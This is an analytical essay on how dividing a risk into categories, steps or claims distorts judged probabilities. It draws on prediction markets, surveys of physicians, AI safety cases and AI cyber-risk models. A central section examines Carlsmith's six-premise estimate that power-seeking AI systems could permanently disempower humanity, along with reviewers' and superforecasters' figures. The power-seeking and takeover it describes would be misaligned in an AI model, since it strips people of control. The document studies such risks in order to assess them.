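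Decisions that involve dividing something between the entries on a list are more exposed to the effects of how the list is split. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* describes an experiment at a liberal arts college where aid was hotly debated and many participants received it. Participants divided university aid between income brackets. They gave more to poorer households, but the amount for households with incomes of $75,000 or less changed dramatically with the arbitrary brackets on the form. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found similar effects on gifts of money and choices between products, but the effects were weaker among people with relevant experience or strong preferences.

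A fixed limit on probability is vulnerable to the effect of splitting for a different reason. Someone betting on IBM can reconsider after estimating, because choosing a bet is a separate step. A rule that compares an estimate with a limit has no such step. Suppose the limit is 20% and a reviewer's underlying belief is 10%. The reviewer estimates 14.5% and approves the plan when the category is one of four entries, but estimates 22% and rejects it when the same category is split into three of six entries.

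### Prices in prediction markets

One might expect people with money at stake to notice such inconsistencies, or to lose money to others who do. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for partition dependence in prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if a stated event happens. If a claim that pays $1 sells for 35 cents, the price implies a 35% chance of the event.

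In their first experiment, 192 traders traded claims on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible results into four intervals. One trading group saw the two lowest intervals combined and another saw the two highest, so each group traded three claims. The Journalist's Resource's *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* gives an example about the temperature in Münster, Germany. One group priced "20 to 23.9 degrees" at 0.354 and "24 degrees or more" at 0.496, a total of 0.85. The other group priced "20 degrees or more" at 0.707.

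On average, the separate claims together cost more than the combined claim, by 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance. If the prices in each group added up to 1, λ in the equal-shares model must be roughly 0.45, 0.7 and 0.8 to produce those gaps. Trading within a group did not remove the bias.

A trader with access to both groups could have bought the combined temperature claim for 0.707, sold the two separate claims for a total of 0.85, and made 0.143 whatever the temperature turned out to be. But the groups traded separately, so nobody could profit by correcting the difference. An organisation that uses only one list also lacks this safeguard, because it has no second set of prices to compare.

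In a longer experiment, 456 people bet over several weeks on basketball play-offs and the football World Cup. Their own probability estimates for separate intervals added up to more than their estimates for the combined interval, by a median of 20 points for basketball and 15 for football. So the effect also occurs when people have more than a few minutes to think.

Sonnemann and colleagues then studied markets they had not set up. In 153 markets on economic statistics, which Caltech says were run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices predicted the statistics adequately but were biased towards equal probabilities. In 6.3 million racehorse starts between 1992 and 2001, bettors overestimated long shots more when fewer horses were running. The model predicts this pattern. With λ at 0.1, bettors would judge a horse with a 5% chance of winning to have a 6.5% chance in a field of five and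 a 5.4% chance in a field of eleven.

Small and large races may differ in other ways that affect betting, and nobody assigned horses to small or large races at random. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialised theory might explain any one of their four results, but argue that no alternative explains them all. The two experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers chose the intervals and could compare prices or estimates for the same event.

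## What happens when a risk is split into successive steps?

People who estimate several alternative routes to a harm tend to set each one slightly too high, and the excess adds up. Errors build up differently in a chain of successive steps, because an analyst multiplies their probabilities. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The probability of the third step, P(C given A and B), applies to a world where the first two steps have already happened, which may look quite different from today's. Splitting a step further should not change the product of the probabilities, so someone who splits a 50% step into two equally likely ones should give each about 71%.

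### How errors build up in a chain

Suppose a risk depends on five successive steps, each with a correct probability of 95%. The correct overall probability is 77%, but a cautious analyst who gives each step 85% gets 44%. Now suppose a risk depends on three steps, each with a correct probability of 1%, so the overall probability is one in a million. An analyst who gives each step 3% is only two percentage points too high on each, but the resulting overall probability is 27 times too high.

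Both analysts avoided extreme figures. This habit lowers estimates for likely steps and raises them for unlikely ones, so it can move the combined estimate in either direction. In Costello and Watts's model, noise has the same effect and also distorts a direct estimate of the whole chain. With a misreading rate d of 10%, the average answers would be as follows.

| Chain | Correct total | Direct estimate | Product of the estimated steps |
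|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 95% | 77% | 72% | 47% |
| Three steps at 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Three steps at 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | About 1 in 800 |

For the likely chain, the direct estimate is much more accurate than the product. Both are far too high for the very unlikely chain, but the product is closer. Splitting a risk into steps may therefore help most when a harm requires several improbable events, and reduce accuracy most when each step is nearly certain. The table only illustrates how the errors could build up, because the model does not cover conditional probabilities.

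### Physicians and two-step outcomes

A baby died of injuries from a prolonged labour after the parents had received misleading advice about the chances of success. The case prompted Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) to run an experiment on how physicians directly estimate the probability of a chain of events. In *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, they surveyed 215 physicians, who had held their medical degrees for an average of 27.5 years.

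In one survey, 67 obstetricians read about a baby coming brow first, a position that usually has to change before a vaginal birth. They judged the overall chance of a vaginal delivery, then the chance that the baby would turn to a deliverable position and the chance of a vaginal delivery if it did. In another survey, 84 lung specialists judged how likely a biopsy was to reveal cancer in a patient with a small growth in the lung. They then judged the chance that the growth was cancerous and the chance that a biopsy would detect the cancer if it was.

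Across all the surveys, 78.1% of physicians committed the conjunction fallacy, giving the two-step outcome a probability at least as high as that of one of its steps. Ties count as errors because an uncertain second step must lower the overall probability. About 12% of the physicians rated the outcome as more likely than either step.

These counts miss some large mistakes. A physician who gave both steps 70% and the outcome 69% would not be counted, although the product of the steps is 49%. Arkes and colleagues therefore compared each direct estimate with the product of the same physician's step estimates. The direct estimates averaged 12.8 points too high among the obstetricians and 19.8 points too high among the lung specialists. Random misreading of memories could explain part of this, but with d at 10%, the noise model never produces a gap of more than 9 points.

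In a third survey, another 64 obstetricians estimated the probabilities of the steps first. Even so, 70.3% made the error, and the average gap was 18.0 points. The multiplication should have been easy in this order, since many gave round numbers. Only one of the 215 physicians gave exactly the product. Hill's search planners were similarly slow to revise their estimate of a whole area after judging its parts.

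Some of the obstetricians may have had a good reason to put the overall chance above the product. The survey asked about one deliverable position, and they may have thought the baby could turn to another. This explanation doesn't apply to the lung specialists, who made the most errors, because a biopsy can't correctly reveal a cancer that isn't there.

Some physicians may have averaged the probabilities of the two steps, as people seemed to do in Carlson and Yates's studies of "A or B". Averaging would make the two-step outcome seem too likely. But an average cannot be higher than both of the numbers averaged, so it does not explain the 12% who rated the outcome as more likely than either step.

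The physicians' answers contradicted one another, but the results do not establish which answers were wrong. A physician who gives the outcome 50% and one of its steps 45% could correct the contradiction by lowering the first figure or raising the second. Estimates of the same step also varied. In the first survey, the estimated chance that the baby would turn ranged from 2% to 93%, so many of the products must have been far from the truth as well.

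### Carlsmith's six premises

Analysts model cyber-attacks as a series of steps, and one of the best-known estimates of catastrophic risk from AI is built the same way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) examined whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Surveys often have AI researchers estimate such a risk in a single question, whereas Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

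His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The table shows his estimates beside later ones from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, and the later median estimates from a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

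| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
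| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 30% | 1% |

Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He called his numbers unstable, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

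Carlsmith also described three ways the format could mislead. People may find it hard to imagine how much their views should change if the earlier premises turned out to be true. They may avoid giving any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the final probability. And the catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He kept the format because an argument with fewer premises, or a single direct forecast, can hide how many things have to go wrong.

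### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report, and Carlsmith collected the reviewers' probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The twelve reviewers with figures there gave overall estimates from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%.

A chain can turn moderate disagreements into a large one. Lifland agreed with Carlsmith on the first and last premises and never gave more than twice Carlsmith's figure for the others, but his total was six times as high. A chain can also make the total depend heavily on a few very small numbers. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. If he had put both at 1%, his total would have been 20 times higher.

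These figures help locate disagreements but are less useful for testing whether people's direct estimates match the product of their steps. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise. Eight of them gave an overall figure within one percentage point of the product, probably because most had simply multiplied their numbers. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose six figures multiply to 44% but who gave an overall estimate of 65%. He was one of the reviewers who worried that the format pushes estimates down.

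### The superforecasters' direct estimate

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later gave almost the same survey to 21 superforecasters. It also asked them whether the product of their six answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that the group's median overall estimate was 1%. The medians it reports for the premises multiply to about 0.2%.

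Multiplying medians can produce a gap like this fivefold one even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent, so the gap alone doesn't show that splitting a risk into steps lowers estimates. Suppose three forecasters each judge a three-step chain. Each gives one step 90% and the other two 10%, but each considers a different step likely. Every forecaster's own product is 0.9%, so that is also the median overall estimate. The median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 0.1%, which is nine times lower than the overall estimate.

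The group's membership may have mattered too. The forecasters first worked alone and then joined a shared platform, where they questioned one another and other superforecasters added their judgments. The published medians use each person's last forecast as of May 2023. A fair comparison would compare each forecaster's direct estimate with the product of that same person's probabilities for the steps, which can't be calculated from the group medians.

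In answer to two broader questions, the panel gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe. That is higher than 1%, but the broader questions allow 130 more years for the catastrophe and do not require all six premises. The 40% for AGI is also half the 80% the panel gave for the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, so both figures can be right, but he questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

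### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination the following year. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast as his main example of a mistake he named the multiple stage fallacy. He argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that listing stages in this way makes it easy to reach a probability that is much too low. For example, six stages at 50% each give a combined probability of 1.6%.

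Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), says the main problem is a failure to use conditional probabilities. Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to win enough delegates the following spring. He should instead have asked what he would believe about Trump and about Republican voters after seeing Trump succeed at every earlier stage.

A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a harm requires three safety failures in a row, and the developers are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, each failure has a 90% chance, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three together gives 12.5%. But once the first failure has happened, the developers are more likely to be careless, so the second has an 82% chance and, if that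 happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct total is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

Correct conditional probabilities can also feel overconfident. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that this meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, followed by a 90% chance of getting through the party convention. Someone who had learned to distrust high confidence might have refused to write down either number, and using lower numbers at every stage would drive any probability towards zero if there were enough stages.

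Trump's victory is weak evidence against Silver's 2%, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The market prices are more informative, since they show how likely he looked to get through the last stages once he had survived the earlier ones. But by March traders also knew how he had won and by how much, which no one could have known in August.

Poor conditioning can also make a chain's overall probability too high. If an early failure frightens people into taking precautions, the later steps become less likely, and an analyst who ignores this will overestimate them. This matters for Carlsmith's fifth premise. He argues that a disaster caused by AI could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects society to waste any such warning, as he thinks it wasted the coronavirus pandemic. He also thinks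 few AI systems would be capable of causing a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, worries that the multi-step format produced Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Soares argues that if someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these two figures.

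In replies that Soares published with the comments, Carlsmith accepts that some common cause could link the premises. He had been considering a higher figure for the fifth premise for this reason. Doubling it from 40% to 80% would raise his total to about 10%. But he thinks some of the uncertainties have little to do with each other, such as how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon people can build it. He would make any common cause a premise of its own. In the example with three failures, an analyst could multiply the probabilities separately for careless and careful developers, weight each result by 50%, and add them to get 36.5%.

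The product rule is not in dispute. Carlsmith points out that some events really do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack soon after winning the lottery. Multiplying is the right way to estimate the probability of such an event, and a long list of steps is not a reason to raise the estimate.

### Steps that the harm does not need

Multiplying the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, gives the probability that every step happens. This equals the probability of the harm only if the harm requires every step. The AI catastrophe Carlsmith considers could happen without some of his steps, because someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore calls his result a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his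 premises.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how much such routes add. Soares thinks the true probability is higher than his own 77%, partly because of scenarios outside the premises. Carlsmith replies that those scenarios make up far less than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%. Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, compared with 30% for the six steps. The missing routes may account for only part of that difference, because the broader figure could also include other kinds of harm, such as people misusing AI.

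Soares and Lifland also object that Carlsmith presents disaster as a chain of steps, when humanity might need several things to go right to avoid it. Lifland compares this to a board game, in which players plan for positions that would make them confident of winning. If many organisations can build dangerous systems, safety requires a state in which none of them releases one. He thinks readers underestimate how hard that is when they are asked only whether particular systems will cause a disaster.

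Soares made up an example in which survival requires three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community that takes safety seriously. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% and multiplies them gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and therefore a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. The individual figures look no less reasonable than Carlsmith's. Someone who reports cautious numbers could thus make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely by choosing which one to break into steps.

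Carlsmith had also presented his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, but that version could not reveal this problem. It used the chance that each premise would be false, and any one false premise was enough for safety. Its result of about 95% is 100% minus the original 5%. Soares observes that such a list would push an uncertain person towards a 63 in 64 chance of safety, just as the original pushes them towards a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe.

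Soares's survival chain has the same weakness he sees in Carlsmith's. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or that a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The 22.5% estimate omits those routes to survival, so it is too low unless all three conditions are necessary.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's and Soares's positions as opposite models. In Carlsmith's, catastrophe requires all of several conditions, while in Soares's any one of several is enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that the second kind of model can err in the opposite direction from the first, because small overestimates of many alternatives can inflate the total. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.6%. If an analyst assigns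 each route 3%, the calculated chance is 26%.

### Does a longer chain give a lower answer?

If the number of steps largely determines the answer, an analyst who uses fewer steps should reach a higher overall probability. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, well below the 12.5% that Soares's formula gives for three steps. But Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his versions consistent, so he was unlikely to find a large difference.

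Soares tested himself in the opposite order. His answers to the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six premises would give a lower figure, then chose numbers for them and got 69%. He treated the drop as a sign that even he had not fully allowed for the fallacy. However, he had rounded his answers to the nearest 5%, and adding 2.5 points to each of the four premises he put below 100% would bring the result back to 77%.

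The study of physicians provides much stronger evidence that people's direct estimates exceed the product of the probabilities they give for each step, although its chains had only two steps. This fits the claim that multiplying tends to give lower answers, but it doesn't support the further claim that those answers are wrong, because the study didn't compare either figure with real patients' outcomes.

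A researcher could test both claims by giving randomly chosen groups short and long versions of the same chain, and repeating this for many events whose outcomes will soon be known. If the longer versions produced lower overall probabilities, the actual outcomes would show which versions were closer to the truth. Carlsmith's chain cannot provide that test on its own, because it will have only one outcome.

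## Where do judged probabilities enter AI safety cases and risk registers?

Carlsmith wrote his six premises and estimated their probabilities himself. In formal safety work, one team often writes the list of claims, scenarios or steps, and experts then estimate the probabilities. The experts see only one list and the team sees only the answers to it, so neither is well placed to notice that a different list would have produced different numbers.

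### Limits on capabilities instead of risks

Much of what AI developers publish about safety contains no probability of harm, so there is no estimate that splitting a risk into sub-scenarios could change. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the risk it creates. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company applies the safeguards assigned to that threshold without having to estimate how likely an attack is.

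The choice of which capabilities to list still matters, because a capability without a threshold triggers no safeguards. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, also point out that a capability may be tolerable alone but dangerous in combination with another. Suppose a company sets one threshold for finding software flaws and another for writing deceptive emails. A model just below both would pass, even if an attacker could use the two skills together to break into a hospital's network. The same model might exceed a single threshold set for the whole attack.

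The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks, divided by type of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These categories can overlap, since an AI system that escapes its developers' control might also carry out a cyber-attack, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

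Risk registers rely directly on judgment because every row needs a probability. A department that splits a threat into three rows has to supply three probabilities, while another department might supply only one for the same threat.

### How doubts combine in a safety case

Judged probabilities can also enter a safety case as confidence in its claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies this using a published template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyber-attacks. The template starts from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides it into the claims that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective and that it creates no risk of novel attacks.

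Confidence in a claim is different from the probability of harm. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunny days are right 19 times out of 20, so people can have 95% confidence in such a forecast. A developer can make a bold claim, such as "no cyber risk", with low confidence, or a weaker claim, such as that damage above a certain amount is unlikely, with higher confidence.

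To see how doubts build up, the researchers took a small part of the template, which claims that the company could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. Three claims support this, and the researchers gave them illustrative probabilities:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day (60%).
- The company updates its safety case within five days of that (90%).
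- The company takes the system offline within one more day (80%).

The reasoning also depends on four background conditions, which makes seven components in all. Multiplying the confidence in the three claims gives 43%, and including the background conditions reduces this to about 20%. Another method is to add the doubts. The three claims have doubts of 40%, 10% and 20%, which leaves 30% confidence, and the doubts about the background conditions reduce that to zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, every component would need a confidence of about 99.3%, and this argument is only a fragment of a full safety case.

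Multiplying the confidence figures assumes that the claims fail independently. Adding the doubts gives the lowest confidence compatible with the individual figures. Barrett and his co-authors say this method assumes independence too, but the lower limit holds however the claims are related. They recognise that the three claims are probably linked, because all of them may depend on the same budget and staff. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, confidence in all three claims together would be 60%, the same as in the weakest. The three judgments are therefore compatible with any answer from 30% to 60%, before counting the background conditions.

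### When a safety argument has more claims

Suppose a reviewer gives 99% to any claim that looks well supported. The table shows the reviewer's confidence in the whole argument, which holds only if every claim is true.

| Number of claims at 99% | If they fail independently | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 80% | 99% |

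If the company requires 95% overall, an argument with five independent claims, each judged 99% likely to be true, passes. If someone rewrites it as ten narrower claims and the reviewer still gives each one 99%, it fails, although the evidence has not changed. A consistent reviewer who saw one claim divided into two equally doubtful parts would give each part about 99.5%, which looks close to 99% but leaves half as much doubt.

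This calculation multiplies probabilities, but the error resembles the one people make with alternative routes to a harm. The argument fails if any claim is false, so each claim adds a way for it to fail. A reviewer who never rates a claim above 99% gives each one at least a 1% chance of being false, however finely the argument is divided.

Barrett and his co-authors note that a safety case with more claims tends to score lower, even if it is more thorough. The method they used, Assurance 2.0, lets assessors correct for this by raising the score with an adjustment factor. Barrett's team calls such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and wants assessors to justify them. Without an adjustment, a developer can score higher by writing a few broad claims, which outsiders will find harder to check.

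The researchers also say that one part of the seven-day argument could have been more detailed. Monitoring might draw on two sources, such as criminals' online chat groups and reports shared by companies' security teams. An attack needs to show up in only one of them, so multiplying their probabilities would be wrong. If each source independently had a 40% chance of catching an attack, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 64%. The researchers use this example to discuss the quality of the evidence, and they keep monitoring as a single claim in their calculation.

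### Formulas that depend on how an analyst draws the hazards

Methods other than multiplying probabilities and adding doubts also have this problem. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve other proposals for NASA. Where they could, they reproduced a proposal's published example, then altered it to see whether the method still gave a plausible answer. They found that nine gave implausible answers. The other three could not be tested this way, two because they had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third because its example was unsuitable.

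One of the main problems was that the result depended on how broadly each hazard was defined, which is arbitrary. Suppose a developer has complete evidence for nine of the ten hazards in a safety argument and none for the tenth. A simple average gives 90%. If the developer combines the nine into three broader hazards, the average falls to 75%, even though the system and the evidence haven't changed. The formula itself depends on how the hazards are divided, so the result would change even if every assessor were perfectly consistent.

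Graydon and Holloway also found that a method can hide missing evidence. In the same example, one hazard has no evidence behind it, yet the score is a reassuring 90%.

Only two of the twelve proposals included a test on people. In one, 31 master's students judged steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When they judged the same conclusion again, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. This is evidence that they liked it, but they had no results to base their opinion on.

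Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. A method that fails in an extreme case might still do better on average than unaided judgment. They argued that its supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show this, because a few worked examples are not enough.

### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

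Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, previously proposed both multiplying confidences and adding doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either method for general use, because both produce very low figures and reflect little of how the argument works. They now want assessors to decide why a claim has several others supporting it, and to choose a calculation that fits.

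The choice can matter more than the individual probabilities. The figures below are invented, and they apply ordinary probability theory to independent supporting claims that each have a 90% probability.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Two claims | Four claims |
|---|---|---|
| All of them must be true | 81% | 66% |
| Any one of them would be enough | 99% | 99.99% |
| Each covers an equal share of the situations the system will face | 90% | 90% |

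The last row gives the chance that the system is safe in a randomly chosen situation. If a reviewer gives 90% to everything, splitting claims will therefore lower the total in the first row, raise it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third. Choosing the right rule removes the automatic penalty for detail, but it doesn't stop the reviewer from giving 90% to everything. The reviewer must also judge whether two pieces of evidence are really independent, because two safety tests that share a flaw may deserve little more confidence than one.

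Bloomfield and Rushby treat judged probabilities as a supplement, to be estimated only after assessors have checked the argument's logic and looked for reasons to reject it. They give one historical example for using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

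They also argue that their new method avoids the counterexamples Graydon and Holloway found. That answers one objection, but it is not the experimental or historical evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for.

### Risk assessment built on decomposition

Safety cases divide an argument into claims, while probabilistic risk assessment divides up the ways harm could come about. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI in which breaking up complicated scenarios is one of the main ways of handling uncertainty.

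Assessors work through a prepared classification of the system's features, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and the tools it can use. They look for hazards connected with each feature and trace how these could harm society. They rate the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The method's designers therefore choose the categories, and the assessors choose the scenarios and judge their likelihood.

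Dividing a power grid into parts can reduce the need for judgment, because engineers have failure rates for parts such as transformers and circuit breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues note that modern AI systems cannot easily be divided this way. Dividing an AI risk usually means dividing a scenario into steps. In the method's suggested formula for likelihood, an assessor judges whether a dangerous capability exists, whether someone would misuse it if it did, and whether that misuse would cause harm. The assessor may have no failure rate to use for any of these three judgments.

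Broad probability bands can hide small inconsistencies. If a band runs from 1% to 10%, an assessor whose estimate rises from 2% to 4% when someone spells out the scenario will record the same band both times. But combining bands can produce very wide ranges. Three successive steps in that band have a combined probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. Ten alternative scenarios in that band, if they don't overlap, could total from 10% to 100%. An assessor who splits one of them into three and leaves each part in the same band raises the minimum total to 12%.

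### Choosing nine kinds of cyber-attack

In December 2025, the SaferAI team published one of the first systematic attempts to quantify how AI changes the risk of cyber-attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each kind of attack, the team estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year.

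The team defined a scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. Five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and standard lists of targets and attack types produce 560 combinations. The team reduced these to nine over several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that had been common and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference.

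One of the main results is that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The team had already removed attacks where it expected little help from AI, so this does not mean that AI makes seven-ninths of all cyber-attacks more dangerous.

The team also divided some attacks more finely than others. Ransomware attacks on small and large companies are separate scenarios, as are attacks on small and large infrastructure, but phishing by amateurs is a single scenario. The team paired scenarios to show whether AI would help attackers move on to bigger targets, but as a result ransomware and infrastructure each count twice among the nine. A different team could reasonably have merged each pair and split phishing instead.

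The nine scenarios have no residual category. Murray and colleagues say that completely new kinds of attack would need a different approach, and that covering a larger share of cyber risk would take many more models. The nine are a sample of attacks, so adding up their damage would not give the total risk.

### Dividing an attack into steps

The team estimated the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things an attacker may need to do, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. They also considered Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, a well-known list of stages with fewer categories, and an attack tree, which would have mapped the possible routes through one particular network.

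The team preferred ATT&CK because its categories suit both simple and complicated attacks. They rejected attack trees because there is little data about particular networks and experts would have had to make too many estimates. These reasons are practical and don't show whether the Kill Chain would have led to a similar estimate of risk.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues discuss how far to divide an attack. Narrow questions are easier to answer and easier to match with tests of AI systems. But an expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on general knowledge of how such attempts turn out, while a list of specific methods will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different methods when they answer the narrow questions, so their combined answers may describe an attack that could not happen. The team's rule, which itself takes judgment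 to apply, was to stop dividing when the choice of parts would introduce more error than a broad question.

Extra detail can raise or lower the estimated chance of a successful attack, because the model contains both steps that an attacker must complete and alternative methods, any one of which is enough. Such models normally include an allowance for unlisted methods, but Murray and his co-authors set it to zero to keep their first version simple. This is a larger omission than that of the mechanics who saw a pruned fault tree, who gave "all other problems" half the share it should have had. It lowers the estimate wherever an attacker has an unlisted alternative.

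Some questions stayed broad, such as one that asked experts for a single probability covering all the moves an attacker makes between computers, which can happen many times in one attack. The team accepts that this is difficult to judge and suggests dividing the question further in future work. Comparing the single estimates with the divided ones would directly test whether splitting a question changes the probabilities experts assign.

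### One reviewer, then nine experts

For each scenario, the team first estimated the risk without AI, using incident reports and data from governments and security companies. One expert reviewed each of these baseline models, and the team usually accepted the expert's corrections.

The team also tested one reviewer's attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was reviewing, along with their explanations. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and three numbers. It also checked only whether he would notice wrong figures, and a reviewer can correct every figure on a list without considering whether a different list would have led to a different total.

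Murray and his co-authors acknowledge that showing experts a finished model may shift their estimates towards it. They suggest that several experts could instead build their own models and then try to agree, although this would require more resources. It would also show how much the estimates depend on the way the risk is divided, because the experts would probably choose different steps.

For just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, human experts then estimated how AI would change the baseline. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

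The questions linked each part of the attack to a problem from a test of AI systems' hacking skills. For instance, an expert might judge how likely criminals would be to complete a step if they had an AI system that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty. The model had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set of answers consisted of 50 judgments. For each one, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. Superforecasters then led an online discussion of the answers, and the experts answered again.

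The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot go above 100%. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of difficulty for one factor.

All nine worked from the same list of factors, so their answers cannot show what effect the list had. The main checks in the two papers compare estimators, tests and levels of AI ability while keeping the attack steps the same.

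A rule meant to save the experts' time could also make the result depend on how the team divided the attack into steps. The team did not ask the experts how AI would change a step that already had at least an 85% chance of success. The experts would therefore consider a step with a 73% chance. If the team had described that step as two successive steps with a chance of about 85.4% each, the experts would have considered neither, and the model could have left out any help that AI gave the attacker there.

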